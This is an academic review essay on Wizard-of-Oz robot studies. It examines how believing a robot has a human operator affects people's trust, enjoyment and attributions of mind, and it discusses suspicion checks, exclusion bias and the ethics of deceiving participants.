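Cameron, Fernando and colleagues (2017), in *You made him be alive*, used a more lifelike robot, Zeno, which is about 60 centimetres tall and can smile or look sad. Their 72 participants, all aged four or over, rated Zeno on a single scale from machine (negative scores) to person (positive scores). Some rated it before it had moved. Others first saw an experimenter press a button on a screen in Zeno's chest to change its expression. The rest first saw the same expressions, which an experimenter secretly triggered from a laptop.

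| Age | Zeno stayed still | Zeno seemed to move by itself | Experimenter pressed the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six and under | 0.88 | 0.24 | −0.70 |
| Over six | −0.67 | −0.17 | −0.43 |

Only the younger children's ratings differed significantly. They saw Zeno as more machine-like when they watched somebody operate it, but they saw it as no more of a person when it moved by itself than when it stood still. Its face may have been enough to make it seem like a person. The button was also part of Zeno's body, and a screen in its chest could make it look like a machine whoever was in control. With only about a dozen children in each cell of the table, the lack of a significant difference among the older ones is weak evidence that control didn't matter to them.

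Neither experiment measured whether children thought it was wrong to harm the robot. Chernyak and Gary (2014) studied this question with a robot dog in *Autonomous Movement Predicts Children's Moral Regard and Prosocial Behavior*. According to the title, autonomous movement predicted both children's moral regard for the dog and how kindly they behaved towards it. The first view depends on this link between apparent autonomy and moral concern, but there could be another explanation for it, since a dog that moves by itself may also be more fun to play with.

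### Showing children the operator

Researchers can let children see the operator at work instead of relying on a button. Kory Westlund and Breazeal (2016), in *Transparency, teleoperation, and children's understanding of social robots*, proposed telling children about the operator before or after they met a robot, partly to find out whether this affected their trust. In *The wizard and I* (2022), Caroline van Straten and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam ran a similar test with 168 children aged 7 to 10, each of whom met the robot Nao once. Some could see that a person was operating it, while the operator stayed hidden from others.

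Children who knew about the operator thought Nao was less autonomous and less humanlike. But the researchers found no effect on how alive it seemed, social presence (the sense of being with another person), how close the children felt to it, or how much they trusted it. This suggests that the children's closeness and trust didn't depend on seeing Nao as a person.

An earlier experiment by the same group had a different result. In *Transparency about a Robot's Lack of Human Psychological Capacities* (2020), Van Straten, Peter and colleagues had 144 children aged eight and nine spend about 12 minutes with Nao, which asked them a riddle, mimed sports for them to guess, told a story and danced. An experimenter interrupted 14 times. With half of the children, she made remarks unrelated to robots, such as that fairy tales often feature dragons and witches, while with the others she pointed out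 things that Nao lacked. For example, after Nao asked for a child's favourite colour, she explained that "robots don't have favorite things". The children then answered questions on a five-point scale.

| Average score out of 5 | Unrelated remarks | Remarks about what Nao lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Nao is alive | 2.95 | 1.79 |
| Nao can think, choose and have feelings | 3.53 | 1.60 |
| Being with Nao felt like being with a person | 3.78 | 3.46 |
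| Nao is like me | 2.74 | 1.89 |
| Closeness | 3.89 | 3.75 |
| Trust | 4.33 | 3.89 |

Every difference except the one in closeness was significant. An operator controlled Nao in this study too, but the experimenter did not mention it and told one group that the computer inside Nao determined everything. So the 2020 experiment changed what children believed about Nao's mind while leaving them thinking that a machine was in control, and their trust fell. Trust did not fall in the 2022 experiment, which changed who children thought was in control.

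Chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference in trust. If the 168 children were divided evenly, the later study had a more than 90% chance of detecting a fall as large as the one in 2020. The fall in social presence was smaller, and the later study would have missed one of that size about a third of the time.

Some of the 2020 results are weaker evidence than they look, because the experimenter had already told the children the answers. She said that Nao "can't be happy or sad", and an assistant later asked them whether Nao could be happy and angry. But she never explicitly said that Nao was not alive, so the children drew that conclusion themselves.

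She also made Nao fail in front of them, by having children answer "pizza" to a question for which Nao had replies only about fries and pancakes, and by turning it to face the wrong way while it kept talking. Nao said the same lines in both groups, but only one group heard them when they didn't fit. That could have lowered trust regardless of what the children believed about minds, though the trust questions were mostly about honesty and keeping secrets, not competence. Van Straten and colleagues offer another explanation, that Nao may have seemed to be withholding what the experimenter revealed.

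Even these children trusted Nao a good deal. Van Straten's dissertation, *The next best friend?* (2021), concludes that such information somewhat changes how children see and relate to a robot but does not prevent relationships altogether.

In a third experiment, *Transparent robots* (2023), the robot itself told children that it was a machine and lacked human mental capacities. This time, both trust and closeness fell among the 276 children, aged 8 to 10, and the analysis linked both falls to the children seeing the robot as less humanlike. That supports the first view more directly than the 2020 result does. Perhaps children find it harder to feel close to a robot when the robot, rather than an adult, says it has no feelings. But the 2020 experiment may also have been too small to detect a real effect, since closeness dipped slightly there too and the later study had nearly twice as many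 children.

### Introducing a robot as a friend

An even subtler approach is to change only how an adult talks about the robot, without mentioning its controller or its abilities. Kory Westlund, Martinez and colleagues did this in *Effects of Framing a Robot as a Social Agent*, with 22 children aged three to seven and a fluffy robot called Tega. An experimenter told some children, "You two are going to play a game together," and called Tega their new friend. The experimenter told others, "You are going to play a game with it." To guard against the bias that Riek warned about, the operator left the area during the introduction and did not know which version each child had heard.

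The introduction made no difference to what children said. In both groups, most said that Tega could think, and all said it could be happy. Their gaze differed, but not in a consistent direction. Children who had met Tega as a machine looked at it more while viewing odd pictures with it (46% of the time against 34%). Children who had met it as a friend looked at it more during its third turn in a sorting game (49% against 20%). Kory Westlund and colleagues suggest that gaze may reveal views that the children are not aware of. But they compared many behaviours using only 19 videos, so a few significant differences would be likely even if the introduction had no effect.

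The study also ended with a milder version of the scene in which Robovie is put in a closet. An adult interrupted Tega's turn to put it away in its box, and 68% of the children said this was all right, some because the box was Tega's home. Kahn's older participants were much less accepting. The researchers attributed the difference to age, since several of the younger children thought grown-ups could stop a turn because they were grown-ups. Another likely reason is that Tega, going by their account, didn't protest.

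Descriptions may matter more to adults. Kory Westlund and colleagues cite an experiment by Stenzel and colleagues in which participants heard that a humanoid robot was either an active, intelligent agent or a device that only followed commands. Participants then did a task that people usually do faster beside a partner than alone. They were faster beside the "intelligent" robot than beside the "device", and attributed more intention to it.

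### A robot that admits to having an operator

Nasir and colleagues ran the most direct test in adults of whether believing in an operator matters, using a robot that announced who was controlling it. The 29 participants, students and staff at the Swiss university EPFL, played three rounds of Connect 4 against a computer, with a humanoid robot, QTrobot, as a teammate that suggested moves. An operator in a booth behind the participant's chair controlled the robot throughout, taking the moves from a program that calculates the best one.

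Just before the game, the robot told 11 people, "I am being controlled by a human," and told nine others, "I am a fully autonomous machine." It said nothing about who controlled it to the remaining nine.

The researchers rigged the game to see how people's trust changed when good advice turned bad. In the first round, the robot suggested the best moves and the computer played slightly worse ones, so participants won. In the second, the robot suggested the second-best moves and the computer played perfectly, so participants lost whatever they did. In the third, the robot suggested the best moves again, and the computer played worse after its fifth turn. Few people can tell the best move in Connect 4 from the second-best, so participants could judge the advice only by its results.

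Over the whole game, the three groups followed the advice about equally. Compared with people who had heard nothing, those told that the robot was autonomous followed its advice less in the second round, and those told about the operator followed it less in the third. Nasir and colleagues report both differences as significant, with p-values of .05, but their test statistics correspond to about .053 and .055, just over the usual threshold. They suggest that after losing, people who had been told the robot was autonomous blamed themselves for ignoring it, while those told about the operator blamed the robot for its advice. That might be so, but nobody had predicted it, and these were two of many comparisons.

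The clearest result came after the game, when the robot asked participants to prove that they were human. The researchers gave no points for avoiding the question, one for an answer without an explanation and two for an answer with any explanation. People explained more to the robot that had called itself autonomous than to the one that had said a human was in control. This makes sense, because there is little point in arguing to another person that you are human. The groups did not differ significantly in how likeable, intelligent or trustworthy they found the robot.

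At the end, participants said whether they thought that the robot had been autonomous or under human control.

| What the robot said | Thought it was autonomous | Unsure | Thought a person controlled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| It was autonomous | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| A human controlled it | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Nothing | 5 | 2 | 2 |

Only seven of the 20 people who heard a statement believed it by the end, so the experiment compared three things a robot might say far more than it compared three beliefs. Participants had some reason to doubt what they heard, because a program can play back "I am being controlled by a human" as easily as any other line. Van Straten's participants, by contrast, could see the person at the controls.

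Nasir and colleagues also regrouped people by what they ended up believing. Those who were unsure whether a person was in control took more of the robot's advice than those who thought one was. No other result was significant. But people were not randomly assigned to these new groups. Those who suspect an operator may know more about robots or be more suspicious in general, and either could affect how they take advice.

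The researchers conclude that studies may not always need to hide the operator. They may be right, but they didn't find good evidence for it. With about ten people in a group, an experiment is more likely than not to miss any difference smaller than about 0.9 standard deviations. The fall in children's trust in the 2020 Amsterdam study was only about 0.6 standard deviations. Groups this small would probably show no difference whether or not the belief matters.

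### Feeling a person behind the robot

Yamaoka, Kanda and colleagues (2007), in *Interacting with a Human or a Humanoid Robot?*, tested 77 university students with an autonomous Robovie robot. Participants watched a video that described the robot as either run by a program or controlled by an operator from a keyboard. This is one of the few studies in which a machine is in control and only some participants know it.

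The students and the robot interacted physically. Robovie made eye contact, kept its distance, reached for people's hands and dodged when they reached for it. After three minutes the students rated it. The experimenter then said the next part was running late, suggested they pass the time with the robot, and measured how long they kept playing, up to 20 minutes. This time is a better measure of enjoyment than a rating because the students did not know it was part of the experiment.

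Afterwards, the researchers asked the students whether they had felt they were interacting with the robot itself or with a person behind it. Fifty-four students leaned towards the robot. The other 23 leaned towards a person or chose the middle of the scale. The video made little difference, as about 70% of each group leaned towards the robot.

The supposed controller made no difference to how much those 54 students enjoyed themselves or how long they played. It mattered a good deal to the other 23, who enjoyed themselves more and played for longer if they had heard that a program was in control. Yamaoka and colleagues suggest that these students were curious about what a program could do and were perhaps trying to work out whether there was really an operator, while a robot with a known operator held no surprises for them.

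I would not be surprised if the split itself were partly a result of enjoyment.

The researchers didn't ask whether students thought a person was in control until after the extra playing time, and a student who had grown bored might well have decided in hindsight that a person had been pressing keys. The two groups that differed also had only 10 and 13 members.

The result for the other 54 comes from a larger group. Students who thought a program was in control generally rated Robovie as more intelligent, so the video did affect how they saw the robot, but for most of them it didn't affect their enjoyment. Clark and Fischer could easily explain this, since someone who learns that a machine has an operator may give the machine less credit and still enjoy the character as much as before.

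Knowing about an operator can make a robot seem more human. In *Anthropomorphism of Robots*, participants saw a robot as more humanlike, friendlier, more sensitive and more caring when they heard that a person was controlling it remotely. The paper suggests that they were describing the operator and treating the robot as an interface to that person. Van Straten's group found the opposite effect with children.

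If so, a rating of "the robot" can mean something different depending on who people think controls it. Someone who learns about the operator may credit the machine itself with less but include the operator's warmth in the rating, so the average may hardly change. Trust and closeness held steady in *The wizard and I*, but some children could have been trusting the adult at the controls instead of Nao. Researchers could check by asking separately about the machine and the person, much as users of Turvy spoke of the assistant and its operator as two separate beings.

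People's behavior is less open to this confusion, though there is little evidence on it. Srinivasan and Takayama (2016) found that adults complied faster with a cleaning robot's request for help when it seemed autonomous than when they thought a person was operating it. That fits the first view, but people may also reason that an operator can get help elsewhere.

### The same words on a screen

Believing that a person is in control tends to make a more consistent difference on screens. Yamaoka and colleagues modelled their experiment on one from 1994 by Yamamoto and Anzai, in which people played a word game on a computer. Those told that their opponent was a person enjoyed the game more and played for longer than those told it was a program. With Robovie, believing there was an operator made no difference to most students and put the rest off. Yamaoka and colleagues think that a robot's physical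 presence keeps people's attention on the robot, whereas a player who sees only text thinks about who is sending it.

The word game result was not unusual. Fox, Ahn and colleagues (2015), in *Avatars Versus Agents*, combined 32 studies of virtual characters and found that people responded more strongly when they thought a person was controlling the character. This counts against the strongest form of the media equation, which holds that social cues alone produce the response. It doesn't refute the weaker claim that people also respond socially to characters they think are automatic.

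A character's feelings can be unwelcome if people think they belong to a machine. In *Venturing into the uncanny valley of mind*, Stein and Ohler (2017) had 92 people watch the same virtual reality recording of two characters having an emotional, sympathetic conversation. Some viewers thought people controlled the characters, and others thought computers did. The researchers also varied whether the conversation was supposedly scripted or spontaneous. Viewers found the scene eeriest when they thought the characters were artificial intelligences acting on their own, although they did not rate these characters as looking any less human. This suggests that it mattered to viewers whether a machine had a mind.

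Language models can write convincing messages of support without a human operator, so researchers can now run the same test with these messages. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact*, tested all four combinations of actual and believed author (human or AI). Messages written by AI made people feel more heard than messages written by humans, but people felt less heard when they thought a message came from AI.

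Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, found the same effect of the label in nine studies with 6,282 participants. All the replies came from AI, but people found them more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them, when they were labeled as human. Participants who suspected AI had helped write a "human" reply also rated it lower. The label mattered most for replies that expressed shared feeling or care.

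That last detail helps explain why belief matters more here than it did with Robovie. "I'm so sorry you're going through this" is worth less if nobody took the trouble to mean it, whereas a robot that dodges your hand is fun whether or not it means to. But Lucas and colleagues found that people were more willing to open up to a virtual interviewer when they thought it was automated, so believing that a person is in control is not always an advantage.

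### Which responses follow the belief

Believing that a person is in control most reliably affects how people judge a machine's abilities. When the robot seemed to have a controller, preschoolers thought Sparky could see and remember less, older children thought Nao was less autonomous, and Japanese students thought Robovie was less intelligent. The children in Tozadore's study also thought their robot was less intelligent. Ratings of how humanlike a robot is change too, but they can rise or fall, probably because some people are rating the operator.

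When there is a robot in the room, whether people think a person is in control has much less effect on enjoyment and closeness. Most of Yamaoka's students had as much fun either way, and seeing the operator did not measurably weaken children's attachment to Nao. Children's trust in Nao held up when they saw who was in control but fell when they heard that it had no thoughts or feelings, which suggests that they cared more about what Nao was like than about who was running it.

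People's beliefs about who controls a machine shape what they say about its mind and about whether its sympathy is worth having, but these beliefs do little to explain why people enjoy a robot's company. A researcher studying whether children will play happily with a robot could probably let them see the operator, but one studying how clever children think the robot is would need to keep the operator hidden.

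The first view most needs support on moral concern, but there is little evidence besides the robot dog study. Briggs and Scheutz found a link between suspecting an operator and knocking down the tower, but they asked participants about control only afterwards. Telling half of the participants about the operator before the robot began to plead would show whether the belief came first.

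## Does the deception work, and does it distort the results?

Suspicion checks have given very different results. In one study, fewer than one person in ten guessed that there was an operator, while in another, four in five doubted what the researchers had told them. Much of this range probably comes from wide differences in how researchers have worded the question.

### How often people see through the staging

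Kahn and colleagues waited until the end of the 50-minute interview about Robovie, just before the debriefing, to check whether the deception had worked. The interviewer said that another child "thought Robovie was controlled by a person sitting at a computer nearby" and asked whether that child was right. The researchers call this a stringent test because the question invites agreement, and a child who believes Robovie acts on its own has to contradict another child. By that reasoning, the 81% who rejected the idea is a cautious estimate of how many children were deceived, since some of the others may not have thought of an operator until the interviewer mentioned one.

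But the children also had a reason not to accept that somebody had been typing Robovie's lines. By then they had spent most of an hour explaining what Robovie felt and how people should treat it, and accepting this would have made much of that sound foolish.

The answers did not differ significantly by age, which matters because the 15-year-olds credited Robovie with less than the younger children did. If more of them had realized that a person was controlling the robot, that alone might explain the drop. With 30 children of each age, a moderate difference in suspicion could have gone undetected, but it would not account for the whole drop. Suppose nine of the 15-year-olds and eight of the 60 younger children failed to reject the idea of an operator, which is about as uneven as the answers could be without reaching significance. Even if this alone led all 17 to deny that Robovie had feelings,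 it would explain only about two-thirds of the fall from 68% to 43% in the share of children who said it had feelings.

*Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues, 2020) tested how a description such as "toddler" affects people's opinion of a chatbot. Participants recruited online planned a holiday by typing to a travel bot. Five customer-support workers played the bot, using template replies for many common exchanges. Afterwards the researchers asked participants how they thought the system worked technically, an open question that avoided suggesting the answer. Many gave confident answers about databases and training. Two coders read all the answers separately and identified the same 13 people as suspecting a human, including one who wrote, "I'm like 90% sure it's not a bot." Most of the 13 had noticed a typing error or a slow reply.

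Khadpe and colleagues give the suspicion rate as 10.4%, which is 13 out of the 125 participants they had planned for. But 140 people remained after those 13 were removed, so the rate was 13 out of 153, or 8.5%. Either figure is best read as a minimum, because someone who briefly wondered whether a human was involved, but took the question to be about software, would have passed the suspicion check.

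Bartneck, Reichenbach and Carpenter (2008), in *The carrot and the stick*, met much more disbelief, though about a different part of the story. In their first study, 12 students named or counted objects in pictures in a tournament, with partners who were supposedly in other cities. The partners were a human, a computer and three robots, which the students saw only in photographs. After each answer, students could reward the partner with plus points or punish it with minus points. The researchers describe no live operator, and they fixed each partner's error rate in advance at 20% or 40%. When they asked informally afterwards, only one student believed he had played with a real robot, and two were unsure.

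For the second study, Bartneck and colleagues used a real robot dog, AIBO, and showed 25 new participants that it could follow a pink ball. Twelve then played sitting back to back with it, close enough to hear its motors, while the other 13 played from another room. Only five of the 25 said they believed they had played with a real robot, and having AIBO in the room made no difference.

Sixteen of these participants said AIBO could do the task, which according to the researchers was technically impossible at the time. The participants' doubts about AIBO therefore did not come from thinking the task was beyond it. People can overestimate what a machine can do and still doubt that the machine itself is doing it. Many of the participants were studying computer science or industrial design, and may have been harder to fool than most people.

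| Machine | What researchers asked | When | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robovie in the closet study | Was another child right that a person controlled it? | After a 50-minute interview | 81% said no |
| Travel chatbot | How did the system work, technically? | End of the survey | 13 of 153 suspected a person |
| AIBO as a game partner | Did you believe you played with a real robot? | Informal interview after the game | 5 of 25 said yes |
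| Nao protesting about its own tower | Was it remote-controlled (1) or autonomous (9)? | Questionnaire after the task | Average of 4.9 |
| QTrobot, when it said nothing about control | Was it autonomous or under human control? | End of the session | 5 of 9 said autonomous, 2 were unsure |

Bartneck and colleagues attribute some of the disbelief to their own question. Asking people whether they "really believed" something implies there is good reason to doubt it, and participants may have believed in the robot during the game and changed their minds on reflection. Nearly half of them named AIBO as their favourite partner, an unlikely choice for someone who thought throughout that no robot was playing.

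Participants also praised AIBO more often than they praised the human partner. If most of them did doubt that AIBO was playing, this supports the view that people respond socially to a machine without believing much about it. But the researchers did not report separate results for the five participants who believed AIBO was playing.

No single question perfectly separates people who were fooled from those who weren't. Nakamura and Imai discuss the same problem in survey experiments in *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks* (2026). In one experiment they reanalyse, people read tips for spotting false news and then answered three questions about the tips. About 82% got each question right, but only 66% got all three right, so the number who had taken in the advice depended on how the researchers counted. Nakamura and Imai show that three checks are enough to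 estimate the true share, provided that, among people who had equally taken in the advice, a mistake on one check doesn't make a mistake on another more likely. Briggs and Scheutz asked two questions about remote control, so alike that anyone who misjudged one would probably have misjudged the other.

### Excuses after the event

After the second tower experiment, Briggs and Scheutz asked participants how far the robot "appeared remote controlled". Those who had made Nao knock down its tower gave an average rating of 7.6 out of 9, compared with 4.4 among those who had spared it. They may have ignored the sobbing because they had realized that someone was controlling the robot. But they gave their ratings after making it cry, so they may have favored that explanation because it made them feel better about what they had done.

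People who spared the tower also had a choice to justify, because the instructions had asked them to knock down as many cans as possible. Giving in to a robot's pleas looks more reasonable if the robot was acting on its own. Either group's excuse would produce the same gap in the ratings as a real difference in belief. In the next experiment, where a second Nao protested on the builder's behalf, the ratings of remote control did not distinguish the two groups. Across both experiments, those who knocked the tower down also rated the robot as more annoying (3.4 against 1.6), which could equally be a reason for what they did or a later justification.

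Asking earlier would help, but a question about remote control just before the robot pleads would suggest the idea to every participant. Nakamura and Imai describe this trade-off for surveys, where an early check avoids one bias but may prime later answers. A reasonable compromise might be to ask participants, before any protest, an open question about how they think the robot tells the red tower from the blue one. Those who already suspect an operator might well mention a person, and the others would have no new reason to think of one.

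### Trying to please the researcher

Participants may also behave as they think the researcher wants them to. The psychologist Martin Orne drew attention to this in 1962, and psychologists call the hints that give away a study's purpose its demand characteristics. In *A Primer for Conducting Experiments in Human–Robot Interaction*, Hoffman and Zhao (2020) imagine a roboticist who shows five students a video of a robot that walks alongside people. Four of the students say they would trust it to be safe, but they may say so only to please the roboticist.

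A suspicion check can show whether people guessed that there was an operator, but not whether they guessed the purpose of the study. Someone who is sure that Nao is autonomous may still realise, when it begs to stay switched on, that the researchers are testing whether people will pity it. Comparing the pleading robot with a silent one doesn't solve this either, because only the people who hear the plea get the hint. In the study by Horstmann and colleagues, some of the 13 people who left Nao on may have been doing what they thought a good participant would do. In the tower experiments the hints conflicted, since the instruction sheet encouraged people to knock down more cans and the sobbing discouraged it. The simplest precaution is to ask people, before the debriefing, what they thought the study was about.

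Measures that participants can't easily monitor are also useful. Bartneck and colleagues used software to record every plus and minus point, and asked participants how often they thought they had given them. Participants underestimated how often they had praised AIBO compared with the human partner. People being kind to a robot to please a researcher would presumably know it, so this extra praise is harder to dismiss than a friendly answer on a questionnaire.

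Operators can also pick up on what the researchers hope to find. Khadpe and colleagues assigned descriptions of the bot at random and kept their five operators from knowing which one each participant had read, so an operator could not favour one description even by accident. A study of protest can't keep the operator unaware of the condition throughout, because someone has to make the robot cry. But the operator could run the friendly conversation beforehand without knowing whether a plea will follow.

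### Leaving out the people who guessed

Before analysing the results, Khadpe and colleagues dropped the 13 participants who suspected they were talking to a person. Excluding them can bias the comparison between groups, even though it seems sensible to leave out people whose responses can't show much about how people treat a chatbot.

Imagine that 100 people meet a robot that protests and another 100 meet one that stays silent. Of those who hear the protest, 30 realize it is staged, and three of them (10%) spare the robot. The other 70 believe the protest is real, and 28 of them (40%) spare it. In the silent group, 2% of people spare the robot, and the rate is the same whether or not they would have realized a protest was staged.

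With everyone included, 31% spare the protesting robot and 2% spare the silent one, so the protest raises the rate by 29 percentage points. If the researchers leave out the 30 participants who saw through the deception, the rates are 40% and 2%, and the difference grows to 38 points.

The 29 points tell us how much staging a protest changes what people do, including those it fails to fool. Random assignment protects this figure, since nobody has dropped out of either group. The 38 points are supposed to tell us how much a protest affects people who believe in it, which is closer to what most researchers want to know. The two figures are consistent, because the protest also has a small effect of 10 − 2 = 8 points on those who see through it:

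0.7 × 38 + 0.3 × 8 = 29.

Researchers sometimes estimate the second figure by dividing the overall effect by the share of people who were convinced. Here that gives 29 ÷ 0.7, or about 41 points, which is too high. The method assumes that a protest has no effect on people who were not convinced, and Nakamura and Imai criticise it for relying on assumptions of this kind.

In the example, 38 is the right answer only if the people a protest convinces would treat a silent robot like everybody else. But trusting people may be both easier to fool and more reluctant to hurt any robot. If so, comparing the convinced people with the whole silent group would exaggerate the effect of the protest. Dropping suspicious people from the silent group as well would not necessarily fix this. A robot that pleads for its life gives people more reason to suspect an operator than one that says nothing, so the same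 question about suspicion would pick out different kinds of people in the two groups.

The example also assumes that people report their suspicions truthfully. Suppose instead that nobody suspected anything while the robot was protesting, and that 31 of the 100 spared it. Afterwards, 27 of the 69 who did not spare it excused themselves by saying they had known it was remote-controlled, and three of those who spared it said the same.

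| Protest group (invented numbers) | Spared the robot | Did not spare it |
|---|---|---|
| Said they had suspected an operator | 3 | 27 |
| Said they had not | 28 | 42 |

Both versions produce exactly the same table. In the first, the protest has an effect of 38 points on people who believe in it. In the second, everybody believed in it, so the true effect is 29 points, and the other nine appear only because the researchers excluded people who were making excuses. Nobody can tell from the table which version is true. The tower experiments could have this problem, because the people who ignored the protest were the ones who reported an operator.

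Excluding participants doesn't always exaggerate an effect. Nakamura and Imai reanalysed an experiment in which people read one of two articles about a planned Ku Klux Klan rally, one stressing free speech and the other public safety. After allowing for mistakes in the attention checks, they estimated that the article's emphasis had a larger effect on attentive readers than it appeared to have in either the full sample or the group that passed the checks.

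How much this matters depends on how many participants a study excludes. Khadpe and colleagues excluded so few that their results are unlikely to have changed much. Kahn and colleagues kept all 90 children. If Bartneck and colleagues had excluded everyone who expressed doubt, their second study would have had five participants. Reporting the results with and without exclusions takes almost no extra work and shows readers how much the findings depend on that choice.

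### What the deception costs

Researchers deceive participants because some reactions, especially judgements of a robot's abilities, change once people know about the operator. An operator also lets researchers test behaviour that robots can't yet produce on their own. But people can't properly consent to a study when researchers hide an important fact about it, and a robot's staged distress can upset them. Briggs and Scheutz, whose own robot sobbed at participants, warn about this and add that attachment to a robot could take time and attention away from someone who can actually suffer.

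The usual remedy is debriefing. Khadpe and colleagues told participants at the end that they had been talking to a human. But people who have learned about a hidden operator will probably look for one the next time, so debriefing may gradually make a pool of regular participants harder to fool. Khadpe and colleagues let each person take part only once, which prevents this within a project but not between projects.

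Debriefing is harder with children. A nine-year-old who has just spent most of an hour defending Robovie's feelings to an adult then has to hear that a person was choosing the robot's words. The Amsterdam study with a visible operator suggests that research on closeness can be done without deceiving children, which makes the deception harder to justify in that research.

The operators may suffer as well. In *Wizard of Awwws*, Rea, Geiskkovitch and Young report from their own laboratory that researchers can find it upsetting to antagonise, deceive or argue with participants through a robot. Ethics boards generally examine the risks to participants, not to the people running the study. This strain could also affect the results. An operator who has to keep telling students they have miscounted, knowing they are right, may start to hesitate or end the argument early. Participants would then meet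 a milder robot than the script describes, and perhaps one that gets milder over the day.

Few researchers tell people about the operator beforehand. *Autonomy in socially assistive robotics* reviewed 70 studies from 2019 to mid-2023 of robots that help people in health care, education and the workplace. In 22 of them, a person controlled at least part of what the robot sensed or did. Users did not know about this in any of the nine studies where a researcher was the operator. They knew in ten of the other 13. In eight of those ten, the users were operating the robot themselves, for example as part of a lesson or rehabilitation, and in the other two, the robot had a screen showing the operator's face. The search favoured robots with some autonomy, so the review is weak evidence about Wizard-of-Oz studies as a whole, though it fits the pattern of the older experiments.

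The same review found that 43% of the 70 studies gave users no advance information about what the robot could do. This probably helps to conceal the operator, because people who don't know what a robot can do are less likely to notice when it does something no robot could. But it also makes their ratings harder to interpret, since some people may be rating robots they have seen in films rather than the one in front of them.

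Esposito, Rossi and Rossi's *Deception in HRI and its Implications* reviews 16 experiments on other kinds of deception, with 2,663 participants in total, in which a robot lied, cheated, misled people by the way it moved or displayed emotions. Trust often fell. In one experiment, a robot denied its own mistake and blamed a human partner, and participants then entrusted it with fewer tokens in a game. But a robot that cheated at rock-paper-scissors was more engaging than one that played fair. In another game, 24 students were no less willing to play again after learning that the robot had lied to them about who was winning. This is mildly reassuring about debriefing, though it concerns interest in a game, not trust in researchers.

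Esposito and colleagues argue that a robot cannot strictly deceive anybody, and that the people who design its behaviour are responsible. They were not studying hidden operators, but some Wizard-of-Oz studies both hide the operator and script deceptive behaviour for the robot. Robovie, for example, had a hidden operator, gave students a false score and told children that it was scared. Suspicion checks test only whether participants suspected the operator.

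The review also uses Sætra's distinction between full and partial deception. Someone is fully deceived if they take a robot for something other than a machine, such as a person or an animal. They are partially deceived if they know it is a machine but still react to it as if it were alive. Most of the children who rejected the idea of an operator might have been fully deceived, partially deceived or neither, and their answers to the check can't show which.

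*Autonomy in socially assistive robotics* points out that users may misunderstand or disbelieve what researchers tell them about who controls a robot, as happened when QTrobot announced its own controller. Researchers could avoid lying by telling all participants that a person controls some robots in the study and a program controls others, and that they will find out at the end which kind they met. But everyone would then be thinking about operators from the start.

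### Suspicion now that machines are fluent

All the figures in the table except QTrobot's come from 2020 or earlier, before most people had talked to a fluent chatbot. The table can't show whether suspicion has risen or fallen since then, because the studies used different machines, questions and kinds of participants.

Participants may now be either more or less likely to suspect a human operator. A sensible conversation is no longer the sure sign of a person that it was in 2015, when Corti and Gillespie published their echoborg experiments, so an operator who follows a conversation well should now attract less suspicion. But the mistakes that gave away Khadpe's operators may have become more revealing, because people used to chatbots that rarely misspell a word could easily take a typing error as proof of a human.

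In a recent study by Miniota and colleagues, only 42% of users named the version where the operator spoke freely, even though they were asked directly and heard a real human voice. This single study had 25 users and no earlier version for comparison, so it doesn't show a trend. Repeating an older study with its original script and suspicion check would be a much better test.

Researchers can also use a language model as the operator. *On LLM Wizards* (2024) explores this for conversations in which a chatbot tries to persuade people, mainly because large studies with human operators are expensive or impossible to run. It doesn't recommend replacing human operators in every study, and it sets out steps for finding a model's likely failures before participants use it. A model would make fewer typing errors than a tired operator, and researchers wouldn't have to argue with participants themselves.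 It would also make the cover story largely true, because a machine would be choosing the replies.

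## Does trust depend on seeing a mind in the machine?

Researchers use the word "trust" for at least three things. People can rely on a machine's competence, as drivers do when they follow a satnav. They can tell it things they would hide from most people. They can also believe that it means well, which is usually why we call a friend trustworthy.

Trusting a machine can mean relying on it, confiding in it, or believing that it means well. Only the last clearly requires attributing a mind to it, because meaning well is having an intention. A driver can rely on a satnav without thinking it cares where they end up, and people confide in diaries. Seeing a mind in a machine might still make people more willing to rely on it or confide in it, but researchers have to test that.

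The studies of believed control measured different kinds of trust. Nasir and colleagues measured reliance by counting how often players took a robot's advice, whereas Van Straten mostly asked children about honesty and keeping secrets. Their different results therefore don't conflict.

### Following a robot through smoke

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016) reports the best-known experiment on reliance, which Paul Robinette ran at Georgia Tech for a doctoral dissertation. A hidden researcher controlled the robot, according to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016). The robot had a red base on four wheels, a lighted sign identifying it as an emergency guide, and two arms holding lit wands.

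The robot led each volunteer to a meeting room. It took some straight there, but with others it first entered the wrong room and drove in a circle twice. While the volunteer read a magazine article behind a closed door, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off the alarm. The volunteer opened the door to find the robot pointing towards an unfamiliar back exit that had no sign, although the way they had come in was marked as an exit.

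All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, including the half who had watched it lose its way a few minutes earlier. The researchers then tried harder to discourage people from following it. In some sessions the robot stopped moving and an experimenter said it had broken down, and in others it directed people to a dark room blocked by furniture. Robinette said in WUSF's *Would You Trust A Robot To Rescue You From A Burning Building?* (2016) that 37 of the 42 volunteers across all sessions followed the robot, two stayed beside it, and three went to the front door and asked the experimenter what was going on. By those totals, 11 of the 16 people in the extra sessions still followed it.

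People could follow the robot without seeing a mind in it, since they follow exit signs too. Alan Wagner, one of the researchers, thought people believed that such robots "know more about the world than they really do", but this may not amount to seeing a mind, since people also say that a satnav knows the route. Robinette made the same comparison, pointing out that people keep following GPS even though everyone has a story about it going wrong. Researchers could test whether the robot's apparent mind matters by replacing it with a lit arrow that had also pointed the wrong way earlier. The operator's understanding of people probably mattered little, because the robot held no conversation and only had to point.

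The volunteers may not have been relying on the robot at all. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other explanations the researchers considered, including that people knew they were in no real danger, were being polite, or thought they had to follow the robot to complete the experiment. The last is a serious worry because someone who has signed up for a study and already followed a guide robot once could easily take following it again to be the next task.

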